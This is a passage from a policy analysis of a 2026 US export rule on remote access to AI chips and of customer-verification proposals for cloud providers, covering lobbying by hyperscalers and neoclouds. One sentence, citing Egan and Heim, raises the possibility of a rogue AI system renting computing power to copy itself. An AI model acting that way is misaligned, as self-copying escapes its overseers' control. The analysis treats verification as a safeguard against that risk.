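An operator also has to keep checking after the chips arrive. If it bought them for local customers and later accepts a large Chinese tenant, the change of use requires a license, even if it bought the chips secondhand. Operators that were already serving such tenants have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, or BIS may restrict what they can import. Import restrictions could be worse than a fine for a company that plans to grow by buying each new generation of Nvidia chips. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS made "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments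 that Chinese companies used remotely, so stopping now may not remove all the risk.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows each user, because it did not consider them the same threat to national security. The exemption matters a great deal to companies like ByteDance and Alibaba, which run very large recommender systems and also develop advanced AI models. Both kinds of work run on the same chips, and the operator often cannot see which one a customer is doing. Ownership records don't show this either, so the operator may have to rely on the customer's promise in the contract.

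The rule appears to leave out data centers in the United States. It covers exports, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, and delivery to an American data center is none of these. Two weeks after the rule took effect, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) pointed out that Chinese companies could still lawfully build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. The Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese companies probably do rent chips in the United States but prefer other countries, because Washington can collect intelligence more easily at home. If some Chinese companies now accept that risk, providers with American data centers would take customers from providers in Malaysia.

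### Five countries and an exception for American firms

The second part of the November rule applies whoever the customer is. Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. This includes chips sent to a Malaysian provider that serves only Malaysian hospitals.

Chips for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, as long as BIS receives regular reports. According to Morrison Foerster, whoever exports or transfers the chips must file them. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

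The table applies both parts of the rule to hypothetical deployments. Each operator wants new chips, and each Chinese customer would use more than 12 million TPP to develop AI models.

| Operator's headquarters | Data center | Customer | License needed because of the customer? | License needed because of the country? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Malaysia | Malaysian bank | No | No, with reports |
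| United States | Malaysia | Chinese AI developer | Yes | No, with reports |
| Netherlands | Malaysia | Malaysian bank | No | Yes |
| Malaysia | Malaysia | Chinese AI developer | Yes | Yes |
| Netherlands | Norway | Chinese AI developer | Yes | No |
| United States | Ohio | Chinese AI developer | Apparently not | No |

The exception has no minimum company size, so CoreWeave, Lambda and Crusoe, which have their headquarters in the United States, qualify just as Microsoft does. Nebius, based in Amsterdam, and Nscale, based in London, do not qualify, although Nebius supplies computing power to Microsoft and Nscale to Anthropic. A new American neocloud with 1,000 chips would have an easier time in Malaysia than a much larger European one.

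Hyperscalers will probably gain the most financially, since they already have data centers and sales staff in these countries. A small American neocloud may never open a site in Thailand, in which case the exception is worth nothing to it. But the exception does not exclude small companies, as a minimum size requirement would have.

BIS estimates that the standard license application takes about half an hour to fill in. The wait and the possibility of refusal are a greater burden, because a provider that does not know whether it may import the chips cannot promise a customer capacity on a certain date. In the two-firm market used earlier to illustrate raising rivals' costs, a measure that adds 3 to the rival's unit cost and nothing to the other firm's raises the other firm's profit from 400 to 441 and cuts the rival's from 400 to 324. American providers are in roughly the position of the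 firm whose costs do not rise, except that they must file reports. They would gain less if customers in Malaysia switched to Chinese chips or rented from a neighboring country that needs no license.

BIS has an enforcement reason for the distinction, independent of any benefit to American business. American authorities can demand records from a company in Seattle and prosecute its managers. But to investigate Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company they suspect of helping Chinese customers obtain chips, they had to rely partly on Nvidia's records and Singapore's police.

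An American headquarters is still a rough measure of trustworthiness. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a Washington think tank's analysis of an earlier export rule, observes that American and allied providers, both hyperscalers and neoclouds, follow economic logic rather than national security priorities. They go where power is cheap and governments offer incentives, which may be places that are not reliably aligned with the United States. A careless American neocloud in Malaysia could rent its chips to a Chinese front company as easily as a careless Malaysian one could. The American neocloud would be breaking the first part of the rule if the volume were large enough, but nobody would have reviewed its customers before it received the chips.

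Nanos and his coauthors at SemiAnalysis offer evidence that chips are being diverted through the region. They estimate that China has received restricted Nvidia chips that use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, or about a million chips at 1.5 kilowatts each. By value, China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Some of this gap is innocent, because China records where goods were made, Taiwan records where it shipped them, and the category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell. But the servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, a price that fits very little other than AI servers. The trade figures are better evidence that diversion occurs than of its exact amount, which SemiAnalysis estimates partly from private sources.

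### The first weeks

Foreign and regional providers have suffered the early losses. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. The server makers Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver machines already on order. There are also reports that data center owners with Chinese tenants have begun trying to sell their Nvidia hardware and that lenders have frozen financing for such projects.

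SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is about half of what all neoclouds earned in 2025, by Synergy Research Group's estimate. The comparison exaggerates the damage, since cloud contracts usually run for several years and a delayed contract may still go ahead. Suppliers can stop a shipment within two weeks, but getting a license takes longer, and some of the delay may also end when they understand the rule better.

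If the reports are right, suppliers went further than BIS required. Under certain conditions, they had until December 21 to complete shipments that were already on the way when the rule took effect, and orders for American companies are exempt from the license requirement for the five countries. A supplier that halts all shipments to a country also hurts providers with no Chinese customers. Dell and Supermicro may have found it safer to stop than to investigate each buyer, much as banks closed the accounts of money transmitters. It is unclear from the reports whether American cloud companies in the region are receiving their servers.

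Many Malaysian providers mainly served Chinese tenants. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation that found huge data centers from Johor to Senawang had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for leading Chinese AI companies. He argues that this arrangement was mostly the US government's choice, made for good reasons. The providers could reasonably have believed that Washington allowed what they were doing.

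American hyperscalers will not simply take over these tenants. Microsoft would need the same license to serve them from Malaysia, and SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may train their models at home and run them overseas. American companies stand to gain the chips, local customers and data center space that Malaysian providers lose. Nvidia can sell the chips it doesn't ship to Johor to a hyperscaler or neocloud in Texas. If a Malaysian provider cannot expand, local customers who wanted to use it may have to choose an American one. An American company could also lease a half-finished data center from an owner who has lost a Chinese tenant, probably at a good price.

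### What companies have asked for in public

The big cloud companies have mostly opposed export controls, but they did not all want the same thing. The clearest case is the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in January 2025. It divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could obtain chips fairly freely, countries under arms embargo could not, and the rest faced caps on how many chips they could buy. Companies that BIS approved as trusted operators could avoid many of these restrictions.

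SemiAnalysis thought the rule made things easier for a few trusted hyperscalers, and named Microsoft, Google and Amazon. In its headline, it accused Microsoft of "regulatory capture" and mentioned Oracle's "tears". Of the measures discussed here, this one came closest to protecting the largest providers from competition, because a company needed scale to make the most of the trusted status.

The companies' own statements only partly fit that account. On the day the rule came out, Brad Smith said Microsoft was confident that it could comply fully with the security standards. Six weeks later, he publicly asked the new Trump administration to keep those standards but remove the caps on middle-tier countries, because he thought the caps would push those countries toward Chinese suppliers. The change would have let Microsoft sell more while still requiring every competitor to meet standards that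 Microsoft had said it could meet. The request would make equal sense whether Microsoft believed in the standards or saw a commercial advantage in them.

Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, wrote on the company's blog that the rule would be among the most destructive ever to hit the American technology industry and would give much of the world market to Chinese competitors. Google told the White House in March 2025 that the rule would burden American cloud providers disproportionately. Nvidia, which wants as many buyers as possible, called it misguided. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed it.

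The GAIN AI Act, which senators tried to add to a defense bill in 2025, divided the companies differently. It would have made chip companies offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. Nvidia said publicly that the bill would solve a problem that did not exist and would restrict competition, while Microsoft endorsed it. Hyperscalers are among Nvidia's largest customers, so they had an obvious interest in getting priority over Chinese buyers. American neoclouds would have gotten the same priority, and the bill did not address customer checks for either group. Congress left it out of the final defense bill that December, though BIS adopted a similar priority for American orders in its January rule.

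### What the press has reported

Reports of private lobbying are weaker evidence than published statements, because they usually rely on unnamed sources and omit the details of what a company wanted. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials from Amazon's cloud business had privately told Senate staff that they supported the GAIN AI Act. Google had taken no position at the time, according to the same report.

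The Remote Access Security Act bears more directly on customer checks. It would give BIS explicit power to control remote access to restricted technology. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 13, 2026, but the Senate had not voted by the summer (Gear Live, 2026). BIS has traditionally regulated the movement of goods, and remote access to a computer doesn't move any. BIS dealt with this in November by attaching its requirement to the supply of chips. The bill would give the agency firmer legal ground if an operator challenged that rule in court.

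The Associated Press reported in late 2025 that Congress had tried four times in about a year to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips through American clouds. Each attempt failed after more than 100 lobbyists for technology companies and their trade associations weighed in. Lobbying disclosures name the bills discussed but seldom the lobbyists' positions, so the number of lobbyists alone does not prove that the cloud companies killed the proposals. The companies did have business to protect, since Chinese institutions had sought restricted chips through AWS and Microsoft's cloud.

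Oracle had more at stake than most. It warned investors in its annual reports that losing the ability to serve TikTok would hurt its revenue and profits, and The Information reported in 2024 that ByteDance was renting Nvidia chips from Oracle in the United States. The November rule seems to restrict both kinds of work only lightly, since it exempts recommendation systems and does not appear to cover American data centers. Nothing public shows that Oracle asked for either limit. BIS gave its own reason for exempting recommendation systems, and online retailers and social media companies of every nationality had cause to want the exemption.

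A hyperscaler with Chinese customers has a reason to oppose checks on who rents its chips, even if the checks would hurt its foreign competitors more. A neocloud whose customers are nearly all American has little to lose from them. CoreWeave and its American peers were less prominent than the hyperscalers in these disputes, and they may benefit from the November rule though they did little to bring it about.

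It is unclear who influenced the November rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen BIS issue a rule it did not write. Lobbyists for American companies would have wanted the exception for those companies, but officials who wanted to spread American technology while keeping it from China could have thought of it themselves.

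BIS put the rule into effect before inviting comments, which are due by January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster has advised companies to consider commenting on the 12 million TPP threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centers. A higher threshold would help any operator with Chinese tenants, including foreign operators. A narrower definition of linked sites would mainly help companies with many data centers, so a hyperscaler that asked only for the narrower definition would be seeking a change that does little for a neocloud with one building.

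## Would verification reduce harm, and can it spare small providers?

A cloud provider's claim to be acting in the public interest is more convincing if the customer checks it supports would reduce harm. The evidence on this is mostly expert opinion, much of it from companies that would have to do the checking. Checks on the few customers who rent enormous amounts of AI computing look more promising than identity checks on ordinary accounts, which skilled attackers can evade. Checking only those large customers also spares small hosts. Most other ways of easing the burden on small providers let bad customers avoid the checks.

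### What checks on the largest AI customers would reveal

Under the scheme that Egan and Heim proposed in 2023, a provider would keep most of what it learned about its largest AI customers to itself. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme but receive reports only on high-risk customers. The department's 2024 draft was broader, since its AI reports did not depend on a customer's risk profile.

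Egan and Heim expected the checks to support other policies. In 2023, a company on the Entity List needed a license to buy advanced chips but could rent them remotely without one. Egan and Heim wanted the government to require a license for rentals above the threshold too, and providers could not enforce that requirement without knowing who their customers were. They opposed a ban on all Chinese customers, which they thought would push China to develop its own chips or rent elsewhere.

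The checks could also show officials which companies were developing the most advanced models. Several developers had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and if these became law, providers could refuse customers who had not complied. Egan and Heim thought that confirming each customer was a real legal entity might stop a rogue AI system from renting computing power to copy itself.

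Know-your-customer checks would reveal little about the best-known developers. Officials did not need them to learn that OpenAI trained GPT-4 in Microsoft's data center. Most of the benefit would come from identifying customers the government doesn't know about, such as a start-up with a hidden Chinese parent, and those customers have the most reason to lie. But large purchases are hard to hide. Egan and Heim point out that buying tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing usually involves negotiations with a sales team, which gives the provider time to investigate.

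For customers who approach the threshold gradually, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 percent, and cutting off anyone who reaches it without passing the checks. A customer who split a threshold-sized project equally among three providers would use about 33 percent of the threshold at each, too little to set off the first warning. The count could also catch more customers than intended, because developers may use two to four times as much computing in total as the final training run needs. A developer could therefore reach the threshold even if the final run used only a quarter of it.

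The scheme also depends on regulators who can tell whether a provider does the checks properly. Egan and Heim thought Microsoft's support gave the government some goodwill to build on, but they advised the government to bring in outside experts to guard against regulatory capture. They also suggested rewarding employees who report violations.

The US export rule of November 2026 applies a related idea to Chinese-owned companies, but it is too early to tell whether it has prevented any harm.

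### The advisory committee's finding

The most influential case against broad identity checks comes from the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a group of technology and telecommunications executives who advise the US president. *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (NSTAC, 2023) found that making IaaS providers verify foreign customers, as the 2021 executive order required, "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign attackers and might cause friction with US allies.

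Large cloud companies helped lead this work. Stephen Schmidt of Amazon and Hock Tan of the chip and software company Broadcom chaired the subcommittee that prepared the report. AWS supplied four more participants, Google two, and Microsoft, Oracle and the network company Cloudflare one each. No neocloud or small host had a seat, although The Constant Company, which runs the smaller cloud Vultr, briefed the subcommittee.

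Scott Charney of Microsoft chaired the full committee, which approved the report unanimously on September 26, 2023, according to NSTAC's *Member Conference Call* (2023). Two weeks earlier, Microsoft's Brad Smith had recommended customer checks to the Senate. The two positions are compatible because Smith was talking about powerful AI and NSTAC about ordinary cloud accounts.

The providers know more than most people about how attackers use their servers, so their role does not make the finding wrong. The subcommittee also included two officials from the US cybersecurity agency and heard from the FBI and the Department of Justice. Some government officials thought customer checks would help them monitor threats, but at least one admitted having no data on whether the checks would be useful.

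NSTAC acknowledged that it had not been shown a rigorous study of the options and could not establish how common foreign abuse was, so its finding is an informed judgment. Tan put the finding more mildly when he presented the report, telling members that customer checks "alone" were not likely to reduce abuse.

The rule NSTAC judged also differed somewhat from the one the Commerce Department proposed four months later. The executive order called for national identification numbers, which the department left out. Some of NSTAC's briefers had objected that checks would miss people who rented through foreign resellers, but the department's draft covered those resellers.

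The i2Coalition, BSA and ITIF cited NSTAC's work when they commented on the government's plans, as did CCIA (2024) and ten other groups in a joint letter. These comments show how widely the industry accepted the finding, but they add little independent evidence for it.

### How attackers could get around the checks

Attackers who work for foreign governments worry American investigators most, and they are also the best at posing as Americans. NSTAC's briefers expected them to use American street addresses, telephone numbers and internet connections. The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business with China, also objected that attackers could pose as Americans.

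The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024) adds that attackers might get Americans to open accounts for them. A rule that treats foreigners more strictly gives attackers a new reason to look American, and a provider that trusts its checks may watch those accounts less closely. Forgery is also getting easier. *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* (Kelly and Saade, 2025), from the same institute, warns that AI can generate convincing identity documents, faces and voices.

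Attackers do not always need to open an account. ITIF cites Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state-sponsored hackers that used other people's valid accounts and kept access to some victims' systems for at least five years. In 2024, US authorities disrupted a network of more than 200,000 hijacked routers, cameras and other devices that Chinese state-sponsored hackers controlled. An identity check at a cloud company would not have affected those devices.

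Ordinary criminals have less money and skill, so checks might still deter some of them. Suppose a stolen identity costs $50 and an attacker uses a new one for each of 200 server accounts a month. The identities would cost $10,000 a month, which might deter a small-time fraudster but not an intelligence agency. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), researchers at Georgetown University, acknowledged that identity checks would not stop every attacker but supported the checks as an "important and appropriate first step". They had no cloud business to protect, so their support shows that the case for broad checks does not depend on commercial interest.

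Attackers could also move to foreign providers, which the 2024 draft would not have covered. Whether that would matter depends on who is pursuing them. NSTAC noted that agencies relying on American legal powers would face different difficulties from agencies that gather intelligence abroad. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Bulletproof Defense* encourages internet companies to block "bulletproof" hosts, which knowingly serve criminals, partly to force criminals onto legitimate providers that respond to complaints and police requests. Strict identity checks at legitimate American providers might instead push criminals away from them.

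Identity checks also reduce privacy. NSTAC's briefers feared that people under authoritarian governments would avoid American services if they had to identify themselves. They also expected demand for stolen identities to grow, and more personal data to leak when hackers broke into providers.

Some of these objections are much weaker against a rule for large-scale AI computing.

| Objection | Broad identity checks | Checks on large AI customers |
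|---|---|---|
| Stolen or invented identities | Strong, because one plausible person can open a cheap account | Weaker, because the buyer has to negotiate a large contract |
| Shell companies | Strong | Strong, though a provider can spend days investigating each buyer |
| Hijacked accounts and devices | Strong | Weak, because training a large model takes too much computing to go unnoticed for long |
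| Moving to foreign providers | Strong, because ordinary servers are available almost everywhere | Moderate, because US export controls on chips can reach foreign data centers |
| Buying hardware | Strong, because a server is cheap | Weak for most customers, but strong for rich companies and governments |
| Splitting up the work | Weak, because each account needs a check anyway | Strong |
| Loss of privacy | Strong, because the rule affects everyone who opens an account | Weaker, because it affects a few companies, though their plans may be trade secrets |

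A rule for large AI customers has a different weakness, because an attacker may not need to train a large model. Feldgoise and Dohmen point out that criminals had recently used Llama 2, a model that Meta lets anyone download. A check on large training runs would not detect this. Feldgoise and Dohmen wanted the Commerce Department to explain why it meant to monitor the training of models more than their use, and to delay the AI reports until allied countries adopted similar rules.

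They wanted the broad identity checks first, the reverse of BSA's priorities. The disagreement is partly about goals. Broad checks are not very effective, but they address attacks that already happen every day. Narrow checks are harder to evade but address a rarer and more speculative danger.

### An exemption for providers that fight abuse

Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's (2024) draft rule, a provider could ask for an exemption from identity checks if it ran an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program". Such a program looks for suspicious behavior throughout the life of an account, whereas an identity check happens mainly when a customer opens the account.

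The provider would have to list warning signs, such as inconsistent identity details or unusual activity, and set up procedures to detect them. It would respond to each one, for instance by contacting the customer, watching the account or closing it. A senior manager or the board would have to approve the program, and the provider would have to train staff, oversee its resellers and keep the program current.

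The Commerce Secretary would decide on each application for an exemption after consulting the defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs. A provider would have a stronger case if it voluntarily helped police investigations or joined a consortium that developed ways to detect attackers without exposing customers' data. Exempt providers would still have to report foreign customers' AI training.

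The Institute for Security and Technology thought these programs would achieve more than identity checks would, and wanted the department to make them the default. It also saw practical problems with the exemption, because the draft did not specify what a successful program had to contain and the department could revoke an exemption at any time, suddenly leaving the provider in breach of the identity-check rule.

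According to Kelley Drye's *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024), providers would have had one year from publication of a final rule to comply, though the department was considering an adjustment period. A provider that spent that year applying unsuccessfully for an exemption would have had no identity program ready. The institute wanted the department to pause the deadline for providers making a good-faith effort, publish minimum requirements, and let providers fix problems before losing an exemption.

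Without those changes, the exemption would probably have favored firms with large security teams. A hyperscaler could apply for it and also build an identity program in case the application failed. A small host could hardly afford to do both, and the institute expected uncertainty to lead some providers to choose identity checks. Small firms might then have paid to meet a requirement that large firms escaped.

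Large providers also have more accounts and see more abuse, so they can train better detection software. NSTAC observed that small and mid-size providers do not always have protection even against common forms of abuse, because of the cost and because nobody has agreed on which tools work. Some tools are not for sale, so companies have to build their own.

The department tried to limit this advantage. It wanted each program to suit the provider's size and complexity, so a small host would not have needed a program like Microsoft's. The consortium was also supposed to give smaller providers tools and expertise.

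Kelly and Saade would open such a consortium to American providers of every size, and later to reputable foreign ones. Members would start by sharing advice and warnings, and those without detection systems would get guidance on cheap or free tools. Eventually, members would use federated learning, in which each company trains a shared detection system on its own records and passes on what the system has learned, but not the records. A small host could then benefit from patterns found in a hyperscaler's data.

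Kelly and Saade disclosed that Microsoft paid for part of this study and that most members of its working group came from cloud providers. Their proposal would help small firms, but it might also make some of them more dependent on large ones. Resellers usually know who their customers are but cannot see what those customers do on the servers. Kelly and Saade therefore expected resellers that wanted the exemption to buy abuse detection from the provider whose capacity they resell, which may also be their competitor.

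Abuse detection can also miss attackers, because their accounts may sit idle for long periods or behave like any other. One member of the working group described attackers who spread light workloads over several clouds, so that no single company sees enough to be sure of abuse. NSTAC's lack of data also made it hard to estimate the value of any solution, including the practices it recommended in place of identity checks.

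### Designs that would spare small firms

A high computing threshold spares all small hosts and most AI start-ups but misses dangerous smaller models. It would also go out of date quickly. In 2023, Egan and Heim expected the computing used to train leading models to keep doubling every six to 12 months. At that pace, after three years the largest training runs would use 8 to 64 times as much computing as a threshold set at the original leading level, and many smaller developers would have crossed it too. Regulators could raise the threshold to spare them, but as algorithms improve, developers can build equally dangerous models with less computing.

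Exempting small providers would help them more than any other change to a broad rule, but attackers would soon find out which providers were exempt. They would lose little by moving to one, because a small host's cheapest server is good enough for many attacks. Exempting firms with fewer than 500 employees could also exempt most of the industry, judging by the resellers that the Commerce Department counted. Headcount would be an even worse test in a rule for AI computing, because a neocloud with a small staff can rent out thousands of chips.

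Exempting low-risk accounts, whatever the provider's size, would make more sense. The department's draft would have let the department exempt particular types of account. Some providers already vary their checks according to risk. Kelly and Saade report that a provider may ask a suspicious applicant to switch off software that hides their location, or to show identification on camera. Providers rarely pay an outside company for a full verification. With an exemption based on risk, most customers of a small host would never need an expensive check, but neither would a patient attacker with a clean payment card and an American address.

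Shared verification services let small firms buy checks instead of building their own systems. A provider might also run the checks for its resellers. But if many providers rely on one service, an attacker who fools it once can open accounts with all of them, and a break-in could expose all their customers' documents. If a hyperscaler runs the service, it may learn who its rivals' customers are.

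Sharing would also make it harder for large AI customers to split a project among several providers. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists. The technique would not connect two shell companies that have different names and owners on paper.

Safe harbors would spare small hosts much of the legal uncertainty that the i2Coalition complained about, but attackers could read the list of safe-harbor steps and prepare for each one. One official told NSTAC that attackers often change their methods in response to new rules, so regulators would have to keep updating the list, and each update would give small hosts more work.

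Relying on customers' own certifications costs a provider almost nothing, but dishonest customers will lie. Under a broad rule, an attacker could certify that it was American, and the provider would have little reason to doubt it. For large AI customers, the provider can check the certification against the number of chips they use, how the chips are connected and how long they run. Certification is therefore much safer when a provider has only a few customers to watch.

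Later deadlines for small providers would give specialist companies time to develop cheap tools. Attackers could still use the firms that were not yet covered, as they could under a size exemption, but only until the last deadline passed.

BSA's proposal to give customers access before verification was complete would also suit attackers, who often abandon accounts before anyone can investigate, according to Kelly and Saade. A provider could reduce the risk by limiting what new customers can do until it has verified them.

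A rule on large-scale AI computing would leave the smallest gaps if it combined a regularly revised threshold with certification that providers check against usage. It would still depend on honest providers, as the allegations against Megaspeed illustrate. A broad rule has no equally good solution, because attackers also want the cheap, quick accounts that small hosts sell.

### Which designs did large providers support?

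Large providers' associations strongly supported the abuse-deterrence exemption. CCIA and the other signatories of the joint letter wanted the government to emphasize it over identity checks, and noted that many of their members already followed abuse-deterrence practices. BSA also welcomed the exemption. This support fits the existing-capacity explanation well, but it is poor evidence of a moat, because the i2Coalition, whose members are mostly smaller, signed the same letter.

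BSA also wanted providers to qualify automatically if they met recognized standards, such as international cybersecurity certifications. Big cloud companies generally hold such certificates already, while a small host would have to pay for an audit. With a certificate, both would avoid the uncertainty of applying to the government. But these standards mainly cover how a company protects its own systems and data, so meeting them would not show that the company is good at catching customers who attack others.

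The high threshold that BSA prefers would spare small firms. Limiting AI reports to customers from "countries of concern", as the joint letter suggests, would also spare them, although a Chinese company could avoid that rule by using a subsidiary in Singapore. The limit would protect large providers' sales to allied countries as well.

Neither BSA nor the signatories of the joint letter made an exemption for small providers one of their main requests. This omission is consistent with large providers wanting to burden small rivals, but it is only weak evidence that they did, because the i2Coalition also left an exemption out of the four changes it wanted if the government refused to withdraw the rule.
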